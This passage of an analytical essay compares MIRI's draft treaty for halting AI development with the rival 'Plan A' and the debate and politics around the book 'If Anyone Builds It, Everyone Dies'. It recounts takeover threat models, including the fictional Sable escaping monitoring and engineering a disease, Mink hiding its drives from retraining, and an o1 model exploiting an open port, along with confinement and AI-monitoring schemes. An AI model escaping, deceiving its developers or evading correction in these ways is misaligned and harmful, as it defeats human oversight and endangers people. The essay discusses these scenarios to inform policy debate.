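| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After about 4.2 years, the same ability would take less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would have to report the run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

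One commenter on the draft thought 16 chips was too strict. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe, and on the paper's assumptions an unregistered cluster would need about 1,000 years to match them. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that time would shrink to one year in a little over six years. Raising the limit to 64 chips, as the commenter proposed, would bring that point about 15 months closer. The exact size of the cluster therefore matters much less than whether governments can slow the improvement of algorithms.

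### Finding the chips and watching them

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, register it, and move it into a facility that inspectors can visit. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Companies could still own their chips, and most large datacenters could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their hardware to a bigger facility and use it remotely, as many cloud customers already do.

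The authors expect the largest datacenters to be easy to find because of their size and power consumption. They think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Police and regulators would have to find the rest using sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with the technicians who build datacenters.

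On the same assumptions as before, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. That would seriously breach the treaty, but it would not bring superintelligence close, since the cluster would need about 16 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 19 months. The low limit therefore gives inspectors time to catch a cheat, as long as the cheat does not also have much better algorithms.

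A cheat might also split the chips into small groups. A hundred groups of 16 would cost about $50 million and have enough combined speed to pass the limit in a week, though slow connections between them would waste much of it. The draft forbids owners to link small groups for this purpose and bans research into training methods that would make it easier. It also discusses registering every sale of a single powerful chip, but concludes that few chips would remain unaccounted for once governments had found the clusters.

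New chips are easier to track because so few companies are involved in making them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a registered datacenter. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a separate arrangement with the United States, even though it does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

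Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Chips with only slow connections can therefore run an existing model but cannot efficiently train a new one. Article VII combines limits on connection speed with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they cannot tell what a datacenter is doing, its owner must switch the chips off.

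The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does comparable work in more than 700 nuclear facilities, where it has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory. Computation is harder to inspect because a datacenter looks much the same from outside whether it serves customers or trains a forbidden model.

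Some of the necessary equipment does not exist yet. The draft relied on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a hostile government. Other researchers are working on methods that do not require either side to trust the other's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, for example, proposes devices on every data cable that compute a short code from the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data and use the code to check that nobody had altered it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes workable ways to check many kinds of agreement, but predicts severe political resistance to detailed inspection of mobile devices such as AI-controlled weapons.

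Verification becomes much harder if existing AI systems can do dangerous research themselves, because inspectors would then have to examine how people use finished models as well as check for new training. According to the draft, existing systems as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence very much in this way. That assumption soon became outdated. By early 2026, coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, had rapidly taken over, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The draft had warned that delay could make this kind of monitoring more expensive or even impossible.

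### Banning research

Article VIII would stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training methods that avoid inspection. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. They would encourage work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

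To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced systems. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. A small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

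This part of the draft would restrict freedom the most. It cites American law on nuclear secrets, which classifies information about atomic weapons from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A footnote in the draft suggests that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

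Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that without a ban on this research, better algorithms would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and governments would have to monitor people's homes or give up on the limits. The table above supports their argument. A government that wants to keep the training limits for decades has to slow algorithmic progress or accept much more surveillance later.

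It is much less clear that anyone could define the forbidden research. One commenter summarised the article as setting up a committee to decide what counts as AGI research and then banning it. A member of MIRI's team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details. A vague rule could frighten researchers away from harmless work, but cheats would know from a precise one exactly what to avoid. The draft leaves officials to set the boundary and keep revising it.

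The same powers could help an authoritarian government. The authors answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but the draft asks everyone else to accept more surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

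### Who would decide

An earlier version of the treaty, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025, gave most of the checking to a central international authority. The November draft leaves much more of it to the American and Chinese governments and their intelligence services, because the authors think neither government would rely on anyone else's findings.

These two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate inspections, keep the list of approved methods and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Council decisions would require consensus, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions.

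The authors see requiring consensus as protection against political pressure to relax the rules, but it also makes the rules hard to tighten. If algorithms improved faster than expected and the limit had to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, China or the United States could block the change after 30 days.

Inspections have a similar weakness. Under Article X, a country must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request, up to 20 times a year. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States could veto an inspection of an American site, and China could veto one in China. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The draft's other safeguards would have to make up for this. Each country could keep using its satellites and spies, and members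 would offer asylum to anyone who reported a secret project.

### Countries that cheat or stay out

Members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement, except with special permission. People in those countries could still rent monitored chips in a member state. Access to chips is meant to be a strong reason to join.

If a country went ahead anyway, Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions", whether or not the offender had signed. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member taking such action would have to keep it proportionate, publicly state its purpose and what would end it, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would agree not to retaliate,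 and the Council would review the action afterwards.

This is a more careful version of the op-ed's demand for airstrikes on rogue datacenters, because it limits what an attacker may do and gives the target a way to end the attack. But the definition in Article II makes the grounds for action very broad. If a country outside the agreement trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3, the members would assume it was trying to build superintelligence. They would have to show that force was necessary, but not that the model was dangerous.

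Article XII is based on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not one, so Article XII depends on the argument that the speed and scale of the danger justify acting first. The precedents cited include Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Governments have therefore taken such action before, but these cases don't establish that other countries regard it as lawful. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so it gives no protection against retaliation by a nuclear-armed country that never joined.

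Leaving would be difficult too. A member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and the authors did not readily find any treaty with comparable conditions. They had North Korea in mind, which left the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired theirs without ever joining. The NPT can still count as a success despite these four failures because it kept the number of nuclear powers low, but in MIRI's view a halt would fail if even one country built superintelligence.

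### Why the United States and China might sign

A halt by one country alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page for a meeting of verification researchers, reports that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said a collective slowdown would be preferable. It adds that competition makes it unattractive for any company or country to slow down by itself.

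Reliable verification would remove one reason to refuse the agreement, the fear that the other side will cheat, but it would not give a government a reason to want it. China, which is behind, might welcome an agreement that held both countries to the same level. The United States would be giving up its lead, which the proposal lists as a drawback. One commenter doubted that any superpower would permanently hand over so much power, and noted that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic weapons after the Second World War.

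A member of MIRI's team answered that the draft is meant for a world in which some leaders are already seriously worried about superintelligence. In that world, a country that refused to join would not stay free to develop AI, because members would deny it chips and might disrupt its projects. This reasonably explains why smaller countries would follow once the two largest had agreed. It does not explain how those two would come to agree, since no coalition would yet exist to force either of them. MIRI relies on persuading their leaders that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

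The paper also describes a gradual route. The two governments might begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids or hospitals. They could then exchange confidential information about their datacenters and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate the limits while testing ways to verify them. Earlier arms control developed in a similar way. The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, about as long as MIRI's researchers in 2023 expected the world to have before AGI.

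### Plan A, a supervised build-up

The most detailed rival proposal is *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A" through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan begins much like MIRI's agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move these into datacenters that both sides can inspect. But from the early 2030s, they let companies train more capable systems there, under a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries.

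In the mid-2030s the governments stop at systems about as capable as the greatest human experts. They assume these systems may be misaligned and rely on confinement. The connections out of the datacenters are so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out, guards search people for storage devices, and other AI systems watch everything the models do. Billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment. The governments allow superintelligence only when they are very confident this work has succeeded.

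MIRI's plan would forbid people to publish methods that make AI much more capable, while Plan A would require companies to publish what they discover, so that none of them can profit from a secret breakthrough or hide a dangerous one. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues that people could then learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. The risk is that somebody outside the inspected datacenters could use the published methods too. Plan A tries to limit this by steering companies toward larger training runs and away from better algorithms, but several readers doubted that this would be enough.

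In November 2025, supporters of Plan A were already making their main objection in the comments under MIRI's draft. One agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it definitely would. He argued that alignment researchers need time but also benefit from money, computing power and more capable AI systems, both as assistants and as subjects for experiments. He thought MIRI would ban so much AI research that it would slow the practical safety work that could bring a halt to a successful end.

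Another commenter replied that the governing body could change the rules, and that safety researchers who needed a large amount of computing power could apply for it and have independent experts check the request. The draft does let the technical body allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities it considers safe, and redraw the boundary of forbidden research. The supporter of Plan A answered that if the body started approving more capable systems, the world would be back in Plan A.

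He was largely right, but the plans' different defaults still matter. Under MIRI's draft, capable systems stay forbidden unless officials approve an exception and neither China nor the United States objects. Under Plan A, both governments have agreed in advance to keep raising the limit on capability. A cautious government could move slowly under either plan, but powerful models would be much easier to get under Plan A, both for safety researchers and for companies that mainly wanted to sell them.

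MIRI's deeper disagreement is about whether capable AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt it because an AI that could solve the hard parts of alignment may already be too dangerous to use, which is much the same argument Yudkowsky made in 2022 against weak pivotal acts. Researchers would need the AI either to be aligned already or to do honest work under guard, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. Advocates of Plan A expect a range of ability in which AI systems match the best human researchers but cannot escape a well-guarded datacenter, though nobody has tested this with systems that capable.

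Plan A also expresses doubt that a long halt would survive, citing the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the short life of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A supporter reported that such agreements often broke down in war games. But the NPT has been in force since 1970, and the treaty on medium-range missiles lasted 32 years. This record suggests that a halt could last for decades but that nobody should count on it. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to choose between keeping the agreement while a secret project catches up and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

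The risk of secret projects limits how long either plan could safely last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government hiding 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This is one reason the group wants to complete its plan by about 2040. MIRI's proposed ban on research, if it worked, might lengthen that period because a secret project could not draw on discoveries made elsewhere.

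The consequences of a collapse would also differ. If MIRI's agreement collapsed after 15 years, countries would resume the race with AI not much better than when they stopped, and perhaps little progress on alignment. If Plan A collapsed in the late 2030s, they would have learned much more about alignment, but each side would already have vast numbers of systems as capable as the best human scientists and be much closer to superintelligence.

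## 2025 to 2026: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the political response

MIRI wrote its treaty drafts for a world in which some leaders are already seriously worried about superintelligence. It hoped to help bring about that world with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. According to Kirkus Reviews, they addressed it to politicians, chief executives, policymakers and the general public.

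Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down, as The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports. He said anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

### From premises to a halt

The title is a conditional claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares qualify it. They write that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They leave open that people could one day build one safely. Their argument for a halt has seven steps, most of which appear in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025):

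1. Developers grow AI systems without understanding them. Engineers know even less about how a model's internal numbers shape its behaviour than biologists know about how DNA shapes a person's.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also gives it drives, because success takes persistence.
3. These drives will almost certainly differ from the ones the developers wanted, in ways that may appear only when the system has more power than it had in training.
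4. A superintelligence with such drives would kill people without hating them, much as people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land.
5. People would lose any fight against it.
6. Nobody would get a second try, and companies racing one another will not solve the problem on the first.
7. All this is true whoever builds the machine, and wherever they do it.

If every step is right, no company or country can protect anyone just by being careful itself. Everyone has to stop.

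The second step is probably the least familiar. *The Problem* (2025), an essay MIRI wrote independently of the book, argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A review in Lawfare quotes the book's shorter version, that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want". Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of o1, an OpenAI model that had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so the model found a port that someone had left open, started the server itself and finished the challenge. The model was persistent, but it was pursuing the task people had given it, so the example does not show that a model can acquire a goal of its own.

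For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users talking. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the example in *Book Review* (2025). In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat with constant delight. In more complicated versions, Mink might prefer artificial partners to human ones and kill the humans. Strings of nonsense text might satisfy it more than conversation does, as opioids can satisfy people more than ordinary pleasures. Or it might turn out to like angry partners best, for no reason anyone could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications at once, and to hide them while its makers could still retrain it.

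The middle part of the book is a story about how people might lose. A company called DeepAI runs a new model, Sable, on all its chips to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable decides to escape and finds a way to pass this aim on to the weaker version that DeepAI releases to the public. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and spread a mild infection that gives people cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, humanity hands Sable enormous computing power. Sable eventually uses it to become superintelligent, and everyone dies.

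DeepAI is fairly careful in this story. It uses a second AI to monitor Sable and never intends to release the large version. If precautions like these would fail, better safety rules at the companies cannot replace a halt.

Alexander disliked the story because it depends on an invented technique that makes one AI, Sable, dangerous very suddenly. He saw this suddenness as the main difference between MIRI's view and that of more moderate pessimists. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the technique was based on a real OpenAI model, o3, and that Sable then stays at roughly human ability for most of the story. He thought the field regularly makes progress in steps of that size.

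### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that bans further progress toward superintelligence. Anyone who gathered a large number of AI chips would have to let inspectors check that they were not training new systems. Governments would also outlaw research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. If a country outside the treaty went ahead, the members would use the ordinary methods of arms control and, if necessary, strike its datacenters, even if it threatened nuclear war in return. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades.

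*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. On the book's website, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* admits that something would be lost, but not enough to justify finding out exactly how large a datacenter can safely be. Because nine such chips would cost at least $270,000, it argues, a limit that was too low would hamper a few interesting projects, while one that was too high would kill everyone. MIRI's November treaty draft doubled the limit to 16, which is consistent with MIRI's description of these figures as guesses.

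They make a much smaller request of officials, which is to signal that their country would join a treaty if enough other major powers did. A country risks little by promising this, because it wouldn't have to stop until the others were ready to stop too.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests conventional political work for everyone else. Journalists can report on AI well, researchers can persuade their colleagues, and ordinary readers can talk to people they know, protest and vote. At least one admiring reader wanted an easier way for a regular person to help.

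Most of these demands, including the airstrikes, were already in Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed in TIME. The main addition is a ban on research, which addresses the source of better algorithms. The op-ed had dealt with them only by lowering the limit on training runs year after year. The book also suggests a numerical limit on chips, while the op-ed gave no figures, and the book's website has a full draft treaty.

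The op-ed was a short magazine piece, and most readers had to take the danger on Yudkowsky's word. The book spends several chapters explaining the danger, with parables for people who have never thought about the subject. It also ends more hopefully. Yudkowsky wrote after the op-ed that he still expected everyone to die, but the last part of the book describes how humanity survived the Cold War and dealt with the damage to the ozone layer. Alexander credited Soares with making the writing more measured. Yudkowsky was less measured in interviews. He described the AI companies to the New York Times as "crazed mad scientists driving headlong toward disaster" and said that the law should treat the better ones exactly like the worse ones.

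### Slowing down without a ban

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, also considers an AI takeover an enormously important risk. But in a short review he called the book's proposal extremely unlikely to happen and a distraction from more practical work. He thought a badly designed ban could also do harm. If it stopped only the leading developers, others would catch up, and the race could then resume with more competitors before anyone had solved alignment.

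MacAskill's alternative depends on a period he expects before superintelligence, in which AI systems of roughly human ability do huge amounts of research, including on alignment. People would first align or control a system slightly weaker than an AGI, then use it to help align an AGI, use both to help with the next system, and so on.

He most wants people to be able to slow down during this period. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a single year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to something much faster. He cares less about when the period begins, and leans slightly toward thinking that faster progress now is good, because an early start would leave less computing power for the rapid phase and would alert society sooner. In the meantime, he would pursue many technical and political measures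 at once, each of which helps a little. If governments want to ban something, he suggests banning particular kinds of AI, such as systems trained to carry out long tasks by themselves.

*Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposed that countries which verifiably pause AI development could send delegates to an international convention. The delegates would draft treaties on many subjects, including limits on AI, the protection of democracy, resources in space and possible rights for digital minds. This proposal makes a pause a condition of joining the negotiations, whereas MIRI's plan uses negotiations to bring about a halt.

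The AI Futures Project likewise aims to delay superintelligence, and its Plan A also allows AI to advance under supervision. According to Axios, the project believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

MacAskill also thought MIRI's campaign might have helped put off a donor he had tried to interest in AI safety. The donor took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, but equated AI safety with stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's op-ed was a big part of the reason. This is a single anecdote and its cause is a guess, but people who advised MIRI to be more diplomatic had this kind of damage in mind.

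### The reply to MacAskill

Bensinger published a long reply in which he at first misread MacAskill as wanting to race to superintelligence without any government monitoring of chips. Other researchers told Bensinger he was wrong, MacAskill confirmed it, and Bensinger apologised for any misunderstanding.

Bensinger's main argument does not depend on that mistake. He imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers, and tests from when he had too few are a poor guide to what he will do now. Bensinger argued that gradual AI progress likewise leaves a gap between the last AI that could not take over and the first that could. He expected AI assistants to be little help in crossing it, because some would be as stumped as their makers or confidently wrong, and others would see that helping was not in their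 interest.

The comparison shows that slow progress does not remove the moment of danger. It is less useful for judging how much people can learn before that moment, and a ruler with ten years to study the general is surely better off than one with ten days. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work people might do in that time, with AI assistance, would be insufficient. A reader asked in reply how anyone could be confident that it would be enough. Neither side can settle this with present evidence. The reader reasonably puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build the machine, since their mistake would be irreversible, but that irreversibility is also a reason to study weaker systems for as long as possible.

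Bensinger objected to counting a proposal's unpopularity against it, because doing so helps keep it unpopular. He asked people who would support a halt under certain conditions to name those conditions publicly, so that others could judge whether they had been met.

He and MacAskill agreed about a good deal but disagreed about whether to halt AI development now. MacAskill wrote that the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable, and he did not oppose monitoring chips. This is close to the off switch that MIRI has requested since 2024. MIRI also accepts, in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, that worried governments might prefer smaller first steps that keep a shutdown possible without starting one.

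### Getting countries to agree

Alexander puts the risk of catastrophe below 25 percent and usually supports incremental measures, such as making AI companies more transparent. He still thought the proposed halt was proportionate for anyone who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's beliefs, and that it mostly followed the methods countries already use to control nuclear weapons.

He wished Yudkowsky and Soares had written less about controlling chips. Passages about bombing datacenters give hostile critics an easy target, and he had never doubted that the major powers could run an arms control system once they had agreed on one. He wanted to know how the powers would reach that agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares have no special method beyond spreading the message as honestly and skilfully as they can, and MIRI's later treaty draft did not explain how to reach agreement either.

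Alexander called the book a "crazy shot in the dark" but not hopeless, because more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI opposed it. Their reasons ranged from lost jobs to cheating at school, and a politician could satisfy many of these opponents without stopping superintelligence.

Alexander also suggested why people who find the argument plausible might still do nothing. It is not obviously true, and if it were, everything would have to change, which would be inconvenient, so they assume it is false. People treat many other warnings this way, including those about falling sperm counts and collapsing insect populations. Ignoring such warnings is often wise. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. But the same habit left the United States unprepared for COVID-19 when the virus was still mostly in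 China. Alexander knew of no simple rule for deciding which warnings to take seriously. He thought AI deserved more concern than most because people would have no chance to react once a superintelligence existed.

In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier was less willing to recommend a book she disagreed with just because it drew attention to the danger. She argued that different accounts of how AI might take over call for different policies, and that MIRI's strict chip controls follow from one very specific account. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the argument does not require a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant AI.

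Mowshowitz is right that a gradual takeover would be just as fatal as a sudden one. But Collier's point still applies to when to halt, since governments can safely wait for clearer evidence only if the faults of dangerous systems become visible along the way.

### How much depends on the odds

In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. MacAskill estimates the risk at between 1 and 10 percent. This difference may not fully explain why they recommend different things, because the size of the risk matters more for some decisions than for others.

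Campaigning for a halt is a better use of someone's time than working on more modest measures if *s* × *g* is greater than *f*, where *s* is the chance that the campaign brings about a halt, *g* is the share of the total risk that a halt would remove, and *f* is the share that the modest measures would remove for the same effort. The size of the total risk doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. For example, a campaign with a 1 percent chance of producing a halt that would remove 80 percent of the risk removes 0.8 percent of it on average. Whether the total risk is 10 percent or 95 percent, modest measures that remove 5 percent of it are a better use of time than the campaign, and measures that remove 0.1 percent are a worse one.

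Mowshowitz made much the same point to a reviewer who accepted the book's account of the danger but rejected its demands as politically unreasonable. The reviewer thought even a 1 percent reduction in risk was worth pursuing, and that frightened people should therefore compromise. Mowshowitz answered that compromise makes sense only if it would help. He thinks smaller measures do more good than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, so he favours asking for them while also supporting the larger demand.

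In practice the two beliefs tend to go together. Someone who thinks alignment is so hard that disaster is nearly certain will also doubt that modest measures can achieve much. MacAskill noted that a person could logically put the risk at 10 percent and still believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew nobody who held both views.

The total risk matters much more to someone deciding whether a halt's benefits outweigh its downsides. If the risk is 95 percent, a halt that removes 80 percent of it lowers the risk by 76 percentage points, and almost any downside is acceptable. If the risk is 10 percent, the same halt lowers it by 8 points. Many people would give up decades of AI progress for that, though the delay would also mean deaths that better medicine could have prevented. If the risk is 1 percent, the halt lowers it by only 0.8 points, and a war over a datacenter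 could easily do more harm than that.

Bensinger tried to argue for a halt without relying on MIRI's odds. If a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, he wrote, you would stop your family from boarding. The analogy is persuasive as long as they can safely wait for another plane. MacAskill replied that the book claims much more than a 10 percent risk, and that he was objecting to that stronger claim.

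The odds also affect whether a treaty would hold. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would obey the treaty out of fear for its own people. They concede that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to defect. But they say the evidence does not support such odds, and that a firm coalition could deter a leader who believed them anyway.

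This concession matters because 5 percent is within MacAskill's range. If a philosopher who has followed the debate for years puts the odds this low, MIRI cannot count on every head of government to estimate 90 percent. The treaty would then depend on deterrence, and its strongest members would have to be frightened enough to enforce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares take some comfort from North Korea, which has never used its nuclear weapons because its leaders do not want to die. That restraint is less reassuring as a precedent for superintelligence, because MIRI believes a country that built one would have no chance to hold back from using it.

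### Did politics move?

MIRI had reorganised in 2024, betting that the public would listen to a blunt warning and that governments would then act. The warning was fairly well received by the public. The book reached number eight in nonfiction on Apple Books, according to Mowshowitz, and Soares found audiences in foreign policy. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who interviewed him, called his demand controversial but told listeners they might be surprised by how many prominent people thought he was worth hearing.

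The record on governments is more mixed:

| Date | Event | Asks for a halt? | Binds anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Yes, until two conditions are met | No |
| September 2026 | American and British bills | Yes, within each country | Only if they become law |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | No | No |
| 19 November 2026 | President Trump's remarks to foreign leaders | No, he opposes robust regulation | No |
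| 23 November 2026 | UN Secretary-General's call | No, he wants a framework for managing risks | No |

All five came after the book, but that is not evidence that the book caused them. A sponsor citing the book, or wording taken from MIRI's drafts, would be much better evidence. MIRI's influence on each is unproven, though MIRI may have had some, since officials rarely say whose briefings changed their minds.

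The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In 2023 the institute had asked for a pause of at least six months, but it now asked for an indefinite prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and when the public strongly supported building it.

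The first condition resembles one that MIRI's chief executive proposed to the Senate in 2023. The second would let the public refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist thought it was safe.

The signatories were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The number of signatures passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

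Not all of the statement's supporters thought they were backing a halt of MIRI's kind. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text allows this reading because it sets no limit on computing power and specifies no means of enforcement. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign" (Mowshowitz, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). MIRI's treaty draft, which appeared weeks later, supports his point, since it included resident inspectors and a ban on research.

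The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Sixty-four percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't support unregulated development, which would include people who wanted safety rules but no prohibition, and people with no opinion.

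By 8 September 2026 legislators in both the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes these efforts against a background of growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. That fear gives legislators a reason to act whether or not they have read Yudkowsky and Soares. Two weeks later the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". In 2024 MIRI had hoped that a smaller disaster might one day alarm governments into acting, but Miotti wrote as if the warnings had already come.

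The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's definitions would cover systems people already use. MIRI's draft treaty limits computation rather than traits, but it would also forbid developers from training many models of the kind they now release.

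Of the government proposals here, the Sanders bill comes closest to what MIRI wants, but an American law could not stop developers in China, who MIRI estimates would catch up in about six months. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress, covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This is closer to MacAskill's idea of slowing down at the most dangerous point than to MIRI's general halt. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders kept to the wider demand and again called for both a pause and a ban (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

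The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, was a more conventional agreement. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Companies could sign without giving up any system they planned to build. Even so, the United States and China, whose consent MIRI's treaty needs first, did not sign.

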